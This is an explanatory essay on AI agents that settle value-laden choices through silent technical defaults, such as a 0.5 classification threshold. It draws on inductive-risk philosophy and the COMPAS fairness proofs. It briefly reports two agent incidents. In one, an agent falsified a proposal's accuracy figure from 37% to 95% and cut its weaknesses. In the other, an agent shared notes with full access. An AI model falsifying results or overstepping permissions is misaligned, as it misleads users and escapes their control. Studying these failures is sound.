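# AI systems that present value-laden choices as neutral technical defaults

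## How a technical default can settle a question of value

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a large share of the technical work that people used to do by hand, including writing software, analysing data and training other models. They often work as agents, which means they use tools to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the output. Requests for such work leave many choices open. Someone who asks for a program that spots fraudulent payments will rarely say how many honest customers it may inconvenience for each fraud it stops, but the agent has to build some answer into the program. It usually uses a technical default, the option that a field or a software library treats as standard when nobody specifies one.

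Most of these defaults are fine. Problems arise when the gap is a value-laden choice, one that facts and method alone do not settle because it depends on what or who matters more. If a model makes such a choice by taking the technical default and does not tell the user there was a choice, it has made a silent default. Telling the user mostly solves the problem, since a user who knows about the choice can overrule it.

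*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers have written about AI agents, gives an example from ordinary programming. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long to keep user data, whether to log personal data, and whether a blind user's screen reader works with the new screen. These choices look like implementation details. A developer approves the whole change, possibly without anyone having made them deliberately. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

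### Errors, conventions and lies

A silent default is different from a mistake. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, had models write code to predict, among other things, which children reported to a welfare hotline would be reported again if the agency did not step in. The agency had stepped in for many of the children in the historical records, and its help may have changed what happened next. A statistician can therefore show that code that learns from all the records alike estimates the wrong quantity for that purpose. No statistician can show in the same way whether a second report is the right thing to worry about, rather than the severity of the harm. In practice the two do overlap, because a model that misreads the purpose makes an error and also picks a goal.

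Many technical defaults don't settle any question of value. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), a study of coding agents, repeatedly gave agents a programming task in a codebase stripped of relevant examples, and counted whatever an agent chose in more than half of its sessions as its default. All four models returned a task's identification number as a number rather than as text. Other programs need to know which format to expect, but neither format wrongs anyone. The method detects defaults well enough, but it cannot show whether a default is value-laden, which takes an argument about who gains and who loses.

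Choosing a default silently is different from deceiving the user. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, gives examples of both under decisions made in ambiguous situations. An agent running GPT-4.1, asked to share notes with someone the user barely knew, assumed the default setting, "Full Access", and shared them. An agent running GPT-5, asked to make sure a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed an accuracy figure from 37% to 95%. The first agent followed a silent default, while the second fabricated a result that anyone with the original data could expose. A silent default is hard to spot in large part because every sentence the model writes may be true, and the model need not intend to mislead.

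### Where the choices arise when an agent builds a model

The clearest cases come from machine learning, because the choices there end up as numbers. A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Suppose a company asks an agent to build one that reads messages to its chatbot and refuses dangerous requests.

The agent first needs a training dataset, the past examples from which the classifier learns. If most of the examples are in English, the filter will probably be less accurate in other languages. Each example also needs a label, the answer that the classifier should reproduce, here "dangerous" or "harmless". No database records danger itself, so the agent will use a proxy label, something recorded that stands in for what people care about, perhaps whether a moderator flagged the message. Zhang and Coston point to a widely used healthcare algorithm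 that predicted spending instead of medical need. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for a single example as the difference between the prediction and the label. The system aggregates this loss over many examples. A mistake about a dangerous request usually counts as much as a mistake about a harmless one, unless someone sets a loss weighting that makes one kind of error count for more.

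The trained classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, ideally the probability that the request is dangerous. To turn scores into decisions, the agent needs a threshold, the score above which the filter refuses. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 for spam and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false positives (here, refusals of harmless requests) and more false negatives (dangerous requests let through). Finally, the agent needs a metric, a number it uses to judge the result and choose between versions. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct.

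An agent can apply a decision threshold without noticing it. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the standard prediction function assigns the positive class whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, a cut-off that scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes as hard-coded. Because the agent calls the function without typing 0.5, a person who later reads the agent's code will not see the threshold there either.

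### A filter for dangerous requests

Suppose the filter has scored 10,000 requests, of which 160 are dangerous. Of these requests, 9,000 score 0.002, and 18 of them are dangerous. Another 900 score 0.08, with 72 dangerous, and the last 100 score 0.7, with 70 dangerous. The scores are accurate probabilities. For example, 8% of the requests that score 0.08 are dangerous.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 | Refuse nothing |
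|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 30 | 858 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 90 | 18 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |

An agent that compares the thresholds on accuracy will pick 0.5 and can truthfully report 98.8%, but the resulting filter misses more than half of the dangerous requests. These misses barely lower accuracy because dangerous requests are rare. A filter that refuses nothing gets 98.4%, well above the filter that catches 142 of the 160 dangerous requests. The Google glossary describes a more extreme case, a model that is 99.93% accurate but never predicts the rare event it was built to predict.

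Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 prevents 72 misses and causes 828 more wrongful refusals, or 11.5 for each miss prevented. The lower threshold is better only if one miss is worse than 11.5 wrongful refusals.

Is it? Some of that question is factual. Researchers could find out how often people who get a dangerous answer go on to use it, and how often a nurse whom the filter refuses over a question about overdoses simply rephrases. But no measurement yields the rate at which harm to a stranger trades against the frustration of a user, and somebody has to supply one. (Philosophers discuss the problem under the name of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis.)

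Balanced accuracy, another standard metric, would have reversed the agent's choice. It averages the share of dangerous requests caught and the share of harmless requests let through, and comes to 71.7% for the threshold of 0.5 and 90.0% for 0.05. Scikit-learn's threshold-tuning tool maximises balanced accuracy unless the programmer names another metric. So two defaults in the same library lead to opposite choices on the same 10,000 requests, and the outcome depends on which function the agent happens to call.

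Real filters involve the same kind of choice. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 benign ones, and optimised its thresholds for macro-F1, a standard metric that averages a score for each of the two classes. Macro-F1 depends on the mix of prompts, and about three in four test prompts were harmful, so the best threshold in the test may not be best for everyday traffic. The study also defines a separate rate for each of the two errors, which readers with other priorities need.

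*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 commercial and open chatbots and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless test requests. Not all of that spread reflects a difference in priorities. Across the chatbots, refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with complying with harmful ones, and some chatbots did worse than a rival on both, which reflects a lack of skill. For any one classifier, though, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

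### Why 0.5 assumes equal costs

The figure of 11.5 is a special case of a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *A* the cost of a false positive and *B* the cost of a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing. Refusing the request is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Answering is wrong with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × *B*. Refusing is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*) × *A* is smaller than *p* × *B*, and rearranging gives:

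*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimises expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states that this threshold equals 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and falls below 0.5 when a false negative is worse. If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.25. If it is 11.5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/12.5, or 0.08, which is the score of the middle group of requests in the example.

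Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs, and showed that decisions between two classes depend on a single probability threshold. The costs need not be money; he mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. He also observed that standard learning algorithms aim to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) traces the same assumption to 0-1 loss, which assigns a loss of 1 to any wrong answer and 0 to a right one, and so treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

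The formula also works in reverse, so anyone can calculate the exchange rate between misses and wrongful refusals that a threshold implies. Refusing above 0.05 makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and refusing above 0.5 makes sense if they are equally bad. The exchange rate can also be set earlier, by weighting the loss during training. By Elkan's theorem, giving each harmless training example 1/19 of the weight of a dangerous one should make a cut-off of 0.5 behave like a cut-off of 0.05. But he argued that such reweighting has little effect in practice with several common methods, and he recommended setting the threshold openly.

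Using 0.5 does not always force someone to treat the two errors as equally bad. In the example only three scores occur, so any threshold between 0.08 and 0.7 leads to the same refusals. The filter at 0.5 is therefore the best one available to anybody who thinks a miss is between about 0.43 and 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which includes many reasonable people in many applications. The default does harm when the true ratio is far outside that range, and an agent that never asked cannot know whether it is. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the formula needs calibrated probabilities. Scores that only rank requests from less to more dangerous are not enough. The formula also assumes that each type of error is equally bad whatever the request, but missing a question about pathogens is presumably worse than missing one about picking locks.

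The problem with default thresholds is well known. The scikit-learn guide calls its own hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives the example of tumour detection, where doctors accept more false alarms because a missed cancer is far worse than another test. Google advises beginners against a threshold of 0.5 when one error is worse than the other. A model's training data very likely includes these warnings, so missing information is not an obvious explanation when it uses the default anyway. *Ethics2vec* (2025) observes that any automatic agent that can err has to weigh false positives against false negatives in some way. The agent's user typically knows nothing about how it does this.

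### What changes as agents take over research

One badly chosen threshold in one filter matters little, and human programmers have been leaving 0.5 in place for decades. The problem is larger now partly because AI agents produce so much work. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a study that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made of its own staff. The study found that the combined working hours of the company's AI agents overtook those of its people in March and were six times as high by August. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. A company that builds agents is surely an extreme case, but other companies are probably moving in the same direction.

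The other difference is uniformity. Analysts with different habits will disagree, and their disagreement makes it clear that there was a choice. Copies of one model may well share the same habit, in which case no disagreement would reveal the choice. Anthropic raised this possibility when introducing a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, saying that as AI handles more research, its distinctive analytical choices could shape what people collectively believe about the economy and society.

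The same problem arises in research on AI safety. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. The agents selected the techniques, generated the training data and trained the target model, while a separate evaluator scored the results. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* covers an earlier experiment, in which nine Claude agents did better than human researchers on a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic conceded that the task suited automation unusually well and that most alignment problems are far harder to define and measure. Defining those problems is much of the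 work, so an agent that takes over the work will also choose the metric. The request filter is also a form of safety engineering. If an agent builds the monitor that watches other agents, the monitor's threshold determines how much misbehaviour goes undetected.

How serious this problem is depends on four claims, which need different kinds of evidence. First, the default must involve a value judgment. Arithmetic shows this for a threshold, but a dataset or a proxy label needs its own argument. Second, models must adopt such defaults without saying so, which experiments and records of real use can test. A model that routinely asked about error costs would be no cause for concern. Third, people must fail to notice the default. One that any competent reviewer notices does little harm, though Zhang and Coston cite a trial in which expert analysts mostly went along with whatever their agent favoured.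 Fourth, there must be a remedy that users will tolerate, because an agent that stopped to ask about every default, even those for numeric identifiers, would not be worth using.

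## Philosophical arguments about whether a neutral default exists

The threshold formula depends on how bad each of the two errors is. When nobody specifies this, a neutral setting would let an agent use the formula without taking anyone's side. Philosophers of science have argued for more than seventy years about whether such a setting can exist, mostly in debates about the value-free ideal.

Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values influence which problems scientists study and what society does with the results. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* says that philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s confined the ideal to the stage at which scientists justify a claim with evidence. Philosophers came to allow epistemic values at that stage, meaning qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency that supposedly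 lead towards the truth, but they still excluded ethical, social and political values.

### Rudner: how much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953) made the best-known argument against the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He wanted to show that even a perfectly disinterested scientist has to make value judgments. He therefore set aside the weaker arguments that scientists have preferences like everyone else and that somebody has to decide which problems to study, since a defender of the ideal can answer that neither is part of the scientific method.

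Rudner's argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A manufacturer equally confident of both could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

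This argument applies directly to the filter for dangerous requests. For each of the 900 requests that score 0.08, the hypothesis that the request is harmless has a probability of 92%. The requests themselves don't determine whether 92% is high enough to answer them.

Statisticians often use a standard significance level of 5%, at which a test reports an effect one time in twenty when there is none. In a footnote, Rudner quoted a statement from a statistics textbook that such levels had become established in practice without any strict theoretical justification. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question in those terms. Because they went ahead, they treated some level of risk as low enough, whether or not anyone specified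 it.

Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment. He wrote that whether working scientists actually make such judgments at particular moments was a question for sociology and psychology, which nobody could settle by reasoning alone. Similarly, philosophers can show by argument that a threshold in an AI model carries a value judgment, but not how often models set one without saying so or how much harm follows.

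### Jeffrey: report the probability and stop

The most vulnerable premise is the first one, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956) used Rudner's own argument against it in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and must say whether the batch is free of active virus. A doctor wants to know before inoculating a child, and a vet before inoculating a pet monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so no single verdict serves both. If the laboratory always used the strictest standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

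The advice that the agent should report scores and set no threshold is mostly good, as far as the threshold goes. With a few lines of code, the agent could show the user how many harmless requests each threshold refuses and how many dangerous ones it misses, and the user could pick. But a filter has to act unsupervised, so somebody must set a threshold before it runs. If the agent hands over a scoring model and the next programmer calls the standard prediction function, that function will apply the 0.5 threshold again. Johnson objects more generally in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that most machine learning programs exist to automate decisions, and that a program that stopped at probabilities could not do the job people want it for.

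Jeffrey mentioned another solution, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. This suits an agent fairly well because an agent usually has one user with one purpose, whereas the laboratory has many customers it will never meet. The agent still has to find out how bad that user thinks each error is.

Rudner anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that to state that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted this among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He noted other difficulties too, such as that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Later writers usually present Jeffrey as recommending that scientists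 only report probabilities, but Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey was more reluctant, writing that the argument seemed to have driven him to that position.

Rudner's regress is real, but it often has little practical effect. Suppose the agent estimated the score of 0.08 from a test in which 72 of 900 requests turned out to be dangerous. The usual 95% interval puts the true rate between about 6% and 10%. An agent that reports a bare "8%" has judged that this is precise enough, and the choice of a 95% interval is itself a convention. But the whole range lies above a threshold of 0.05 and below one of 0.5, so the uncertainty wouldn't change how a user choosing between those thresholds treats the requests. With only 25 test requests, the range would include 0.05, and the agent's decision to leave out the uncertainty could change what the user does.

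Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgments for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An agent that sorts its scores into "low", "medium" and "high" risk to make them easier for a manager to read has to choose where to set two thresholds.

People may also defer to a score that its makers describe as only information. Johnson's main case is COMPAS, a commercial program that gives American judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In its maker's guide for practitioners, the score is part of an initial assessment, and officials do the interpretation and planning, which is roughly the division of labour that Jeffrey described. But Johnson cites research in which such scores swayed judges' rulings, often with wider sentencing disparities for people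 from marginalised groups.

### Levi: a standard that belongs to science

Isaac Levi rejected both positions. In an essay first published in 1960 and reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), he defended the view that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without consulting their moral preferences. He claimed only that this view was tenable on its face, and he described the questions a full theory would have to answer.

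Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains the resulting theory. Levi agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis is a gamble in which the two kinds of error can have different weights, but he thought the weights could express purely scientific aims. A scientist wants both to avoid error and to learn something informative, and these aims conflict because the safest course is to believe nothing new. Levi represented the balance between them with an index of boldness, *b*, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a scientist who faces *k* possible answers rejects every answer whose probability is below *b*/*k* and accepts that the truth lies among the rest.

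The filter's question has two possible answers, "dangerous" and "harmless", so the cut-off is *b*/2. A scientist with a boldness of 0.5 rejects any answer with a probability below 0.25. For a request that scores 0.08, this scientist rejects "dangerous" and believes that the request is harmless. For a request that scores 0.7, "harmless" has a probability of 0.3, so the scientist suspends judgment. A scientist with the maximum boldness of 1 has a cut-off of 0.5 and believes whichever answer is more likely.

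The usual default threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for someone who cares only about believing the likelier answer. It still involves some choice, since a more cautious scientist would use a lower *b*, but that choice has nothing to do with harm to users or strangers.

A filter must either refuse a request or answer it, and somebody bears the consequences either way. People who are 92% sure that a request is harmless can sensibly decline to answer it, just as people who are sure that their house won't burn down still insure it. Levi gives a good account of how an inquirer could settle on a belief without weighing moral costs. But anyone who uses the same cut-off for belief in a system that acts on people needs a further reason for doing so.

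### Douglas: choices made before there is a probability

Jeffrey and Levi both start from a probability that someone has already worked out. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the risk of error enters much earlier, when scientists choose a method and characterise their data, and that they should consider the consequences of error at those stages too.

Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. *Douglas on choices and values in science*, a set of reading notes, summarises one of them. Researchers gave rats a dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over 14 years, three groups evaluated the slides for cancerous lesions and got different results because they applied different standards for what counts as one. A strict standard avoids false positives but misses some real cancers, which makes the chemical look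 safer. The choice of standard affects the data before anybody calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer at a given dose, so a scientist who follows Jeffrey's advice to the letter will pass that choice on without comment.

The filter's labels raise the same problem. Suppose half of the 72 dangerous requests in the middle group are borderline, such as questions about poisons that a novelist might also ask. The group's rate is 8% if the moderators label these "dangerous" and 4% if they label them "harmless". A user who has thought hard about the two errors and settled on a threshold of 0.05 would therefore get opposite results from the same decision, depending on how the moderators define "dangerous". The filter would refuse all 900 requests under the broad definition and answer all 900 under the narrow one.

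The agent therefore has to explain what the scores measure as well as report them. In this case, that means saying who labelled the examples and how the labellers treated borderline cases. The agent does not have to report everything it did before training, because most early steps will not move many requests across the threshold. It can often check whether a step does by retraining the filter with a different choice at that step.

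### The case for shared conventions

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt offers the strongest argument for standard defaults, and it doesn't require them to be neutral. He agrees that every choice of method strikes a balance among the reliability of the method's positive results, the reliability of its negative results, and its power, which is roughly its capacity to produce definite results at all. Improving one of these usually worsens another. The right balance depends on how bad the errors are and how valuable the correct results are, and no universal principle determines it.

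If researchers each struck the balance according to their own values, readers would need to know an author's values before they could tell what a positive result was worth. Conventional standards remove that need. The 5% level may be arbitrary, but a reader who sees the word "significant" knows roughly what risk of a false alarm the author ran. A reader who relies on the result trusts the research community to have set its limits sensibly. Wilholt can also explain why it is wrong for a company to pick a test that is unlikely to find fault with its product. The company has departed from a standard that other people rely on, which is wrong even if no neutral balance exists.

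Fixed standards also limit how far an agent can go to please its user. An agent that let its user pick the significance level after seeing the results would follow the user's wishes but invalidate the significance test.

Wilholt's argument applies to an agent's choice only if there is a convention, which in his sense expresses a community's view about how to balance errors. Scikit-learn's default threshold of 0.5 is weak evidence of one, since the library's own guide warns against it. Most programmers who leave 0.5 in place have probably not expressed any view.

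The convention also has to fit the use. The 5% level developed as a standard for research findings and would be a poor way to decide when to evacuate a building. Researchers publishing a result need a convention in large part because they cannot ask thousands of unknown readers how they feel about false alarms, whereas an agent building a filter can often ask the person who will use it.

Finally, the user has to know about the default. An economist who reads that a result is significant at the 5% level knows enough to discount it, but a manager who reads that a filter is 98.8% accurate has not learned that it treats missing a request for help with a poisoning and annoying a customer as equally bad. The agent could tell the manager this in one sentence.

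An agent that uses 95% intervals in a statistical report for economists easily passes all of these tests and owes its user little explanation. The request filter probably fails all of them, even if copies of the same model build thousands of filters with the same threshold. The shared threshold would resemble a convention, but it could hardly be a basis for trust if few people knew about it.

### Values inside the algorithm

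Johnson extends the debate to machine learning, arguing that a learning program, like a scientist, draws general conclusions from limited evidence. In her version of the argument from inductive risk, whether a program is accurate enough depends on its use. For a program that recognises human shapes, 70% accuracy would be tolerable if it switches on the lights in an office, but a self-driving car needs close to perfect accuracy.

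Johnson also makes a more ambitious argument, taken from the philosopher Helen Longino. Engineers often defend a design by appealing to an epistemic value, for example by saying that one model is simpler than another. Johnson replies that somebody still has to justify preferring simplicity in this case, and the justification will probably depend on the program's purpose and social setting. Simplicity can also take on the values of that setting. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. The original researchers had simplified by treating the male body as standard. Her machine-learning example is the loss function, which engineers want to approximate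 the real loss from a wrong prediction. Real losses have many dimensions, and people value them differently.

The philosopher Justin Biddle has made a more detailed case about systems that predict reoffending. As Sterkenburg summarises it, developers take risks that reflect values when they frame the problem, choose data, trade accuracy against explainability, adopt a conception of fairness, and decide what the system will output and how open to be about it once it is in use. Developers of the request filter face several similar decisions. For instance, they could have it send doubtful requests to a human reviewer instead of refusing them.

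Sterkenburg thinks Johnson reaches a conclusion too quickly, because many design choices have good epistemic reasons behind them. His example is a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers used a convolutional network, which looks for the same small features, such as edges, all over an image. They chose it because a feature that helps to recognise a shape in one corner is likely to help in another, which is a fact about images that favours nobody. Sterkenburg does not claim that the program was value-free, however. The designers trained it on digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and somebody had to judge that these were representative enough. They also measured error in a way that suited the training algorithm, though the evidence did not require it. He concludes that epistemic and other reasons occur side by side, often in the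 same decision.

This seems right, and it matters for agents. If every appeal to simplicity is value-laden, then so is nearly everything an agent does, and the agent cannot tell which of its many choices to mention. Explaining the Ambien case does not require that broad a claim. The dose was factually wrong for women, and better trials would have shown it. The value judgment was in deciding which patients' responses to the drug were worth checking.

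It also does not follow that values must settle a choice whenever the evidence does not. Magnus (2018) discusses what he calls the randomizer reply, that a scientist who faces two equally supported options could flip a coin. If the agent flips a coin between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.05, no value enters its reasoning. But one outcome means 72 more misses and the other means 828 more wrongful refusals, and the people affected had no part in the toss.

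Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward between four ways values can relate to a choice. Values can motivate, justify or cause a choice, and a choice can also affect things that people value. A choice made by tossing a coin or accepting an unexamined default may not be motivated by any value, but it can still affect people's interests. Asking what an agent was trying to achieve with a threshold of 0.5 may therefore reveal nothing. It is more useful to ask who would be better off under a different threshold and whether the user would want to know.

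### Which values may count

Many philosophers writing about machine learning now assume that values influence its design, and they debate which influences are legitimate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys their answers and calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in this field. The ideal still has support in the wider philosophy of science. Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, argues that scientists should always try to keep values out of their research and can use the scientific method to gradually remove their prejudices. Stamenkovic (2023) argues for minimising, but not excluding, outside values when scientists accept or reject claims, partly to respect the autonomy of the people who use the results.

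Both camps have reason to criticize silent defaults. Someone who shares Stamenkovic's concern for autonomy will object that the agent has taken a decision away from its user. Rudner, in the other camp, complained that scientists who make value judgments without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control".

The camps differ over what the agent should do instead. According to the survey, many engineers accept any influence that does not hurt performance. For the filter this is circular, because which threshold performs better depends on whether performance is measured by accuracy or balanced accuracy, and choosing between those measures is the value-laden choice. Other writers say a system must respect particular values, such as fairness or transparency. But people rank those values differently, and fairness has several technical definitions that can conflict.

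Douglas has proposed judging values by the role they play. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence. Under this rule, a company may tell the agent that a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the agent may lower the threshold to 0.05, but it may not relabel harmless requests as dangerous to make the filter's refusals look justified. The rule works well for the filter, but it doesn't settle whose values should set the threshold. Customers whom the filter will refuse might disagree with the company's 19-to-1 ratio. Some philosophers think the answer depends on what other people are entitled to expect, which is close to Wilholt's view. Others think it depends on whether the institutions around the research are in good order.

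The survey itself proposes that any of these approaches must at least produce systems that are adequate for their purpose, given the people who will use them, the methods available and the background conditions. A filter that works for a general chatbot may be inadequate for one that serves poison-control nurses, even if its scores and error rate are the same. The survey adds that there are sometimes reasons to reject a purpose outright, such as sexbots that engage in violent and illegal acts, for which no model would be adequate. Either way, the agent has to know what the filter is for, which it can't learn from the request "build me a classifier for dangerous requests".

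## Mathematical results on what common metrics and losses assume

Several technical definitions of fairness conflict. Researchers proved this for the best-known ones after a public dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores. Other mathematical results show how training on pooled human preferences settles disagreements between people, and where a programmer should specify how serious different errors are.

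### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as higher risk. According to the guide that comes with COMPAS, medium and high scores interest supervision agencies more than low ones, which supports this cut-off.

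The base rate is the share of a group with a new arrest, and precision is that share among the people the program flagged. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the program flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it did not flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
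| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because among people with no new arrest, the program had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, looked at precision instead and called the test racially neutral because a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Reoffending rates at a given score were also similar. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reported that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the White ones and 61% of the Black ones reoffended.

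Precision and the false positive rate are both standard metrics, and an agent could report either one without comment, but they are useful to different people. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, which precision measures. A defendant who will not reoffend would rather know how likely the program is to flag him anyway, which is the false positive rate. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to the company, contrasting the judges who use the scores with the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified. Johnson reads the dispute as another instance of the argument from inductive risk.

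*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore somewhat too high. The error rates hardly change after the correction, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

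### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no program could have satisfied both sides. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of the *pN* people who will reoffend, the program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − false negative rate). If precision is 0.6, there are 0.4/0.6 wrong flags for every correct one, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives:

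false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the program has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 17%. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

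Changing the cut-off does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova found that a considerable gap in COMPAS's error rates remained at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, using three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

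Let *x* be the average score of people in a group who do not reoffend, *y* the average score of those who do, and *p* the group's base rate. When scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who reoffend, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 but the same *x* and *y*, then *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and three-sevenths of 1 − *y*. This is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning the program predicts everyone perfectly. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

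### What the proofs leave open

These proofs apply to every method of scoring people, including human judgment and programs nobody has written yet. No experiment could establish a result that general. But the proofs do not show which fairness criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending one, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. An agent that tests a model for bias and reports only that precision is equal across groups is reporting accurately, but it has chosen one fairness criterion over others without saying so.

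Each way of resolving the conflict has a drawback. In the worked example, the program could keep its precision at 0.6 and lower the higher-base-rate group's false positive rate to 17%, but it would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Chouldechova thought that letting precision differ might be better in some cases, and a court could do this by using a different cut-off for each group. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when she made COMPAS wrong equally often about both groups in the Broward County data, its precision became 59% for White defendants and 69% for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that giving White defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants violates equal treatment. They would rather make the errors less harmful, for instance by replacing money bail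 with electronic monitoring.

The right choice probably depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a harsher sentence, people who would not have reoffended have a strong complaint about unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. She showed that, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between groups in average sentence is proportional to the gap in false positive rates. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a wrong flag may benefit someone. If Broward County had used COMPAS that way, the reoffenders it failed to flag would have had the complaint, and it failed to flag a larger share of White reoffenders than Black ones.

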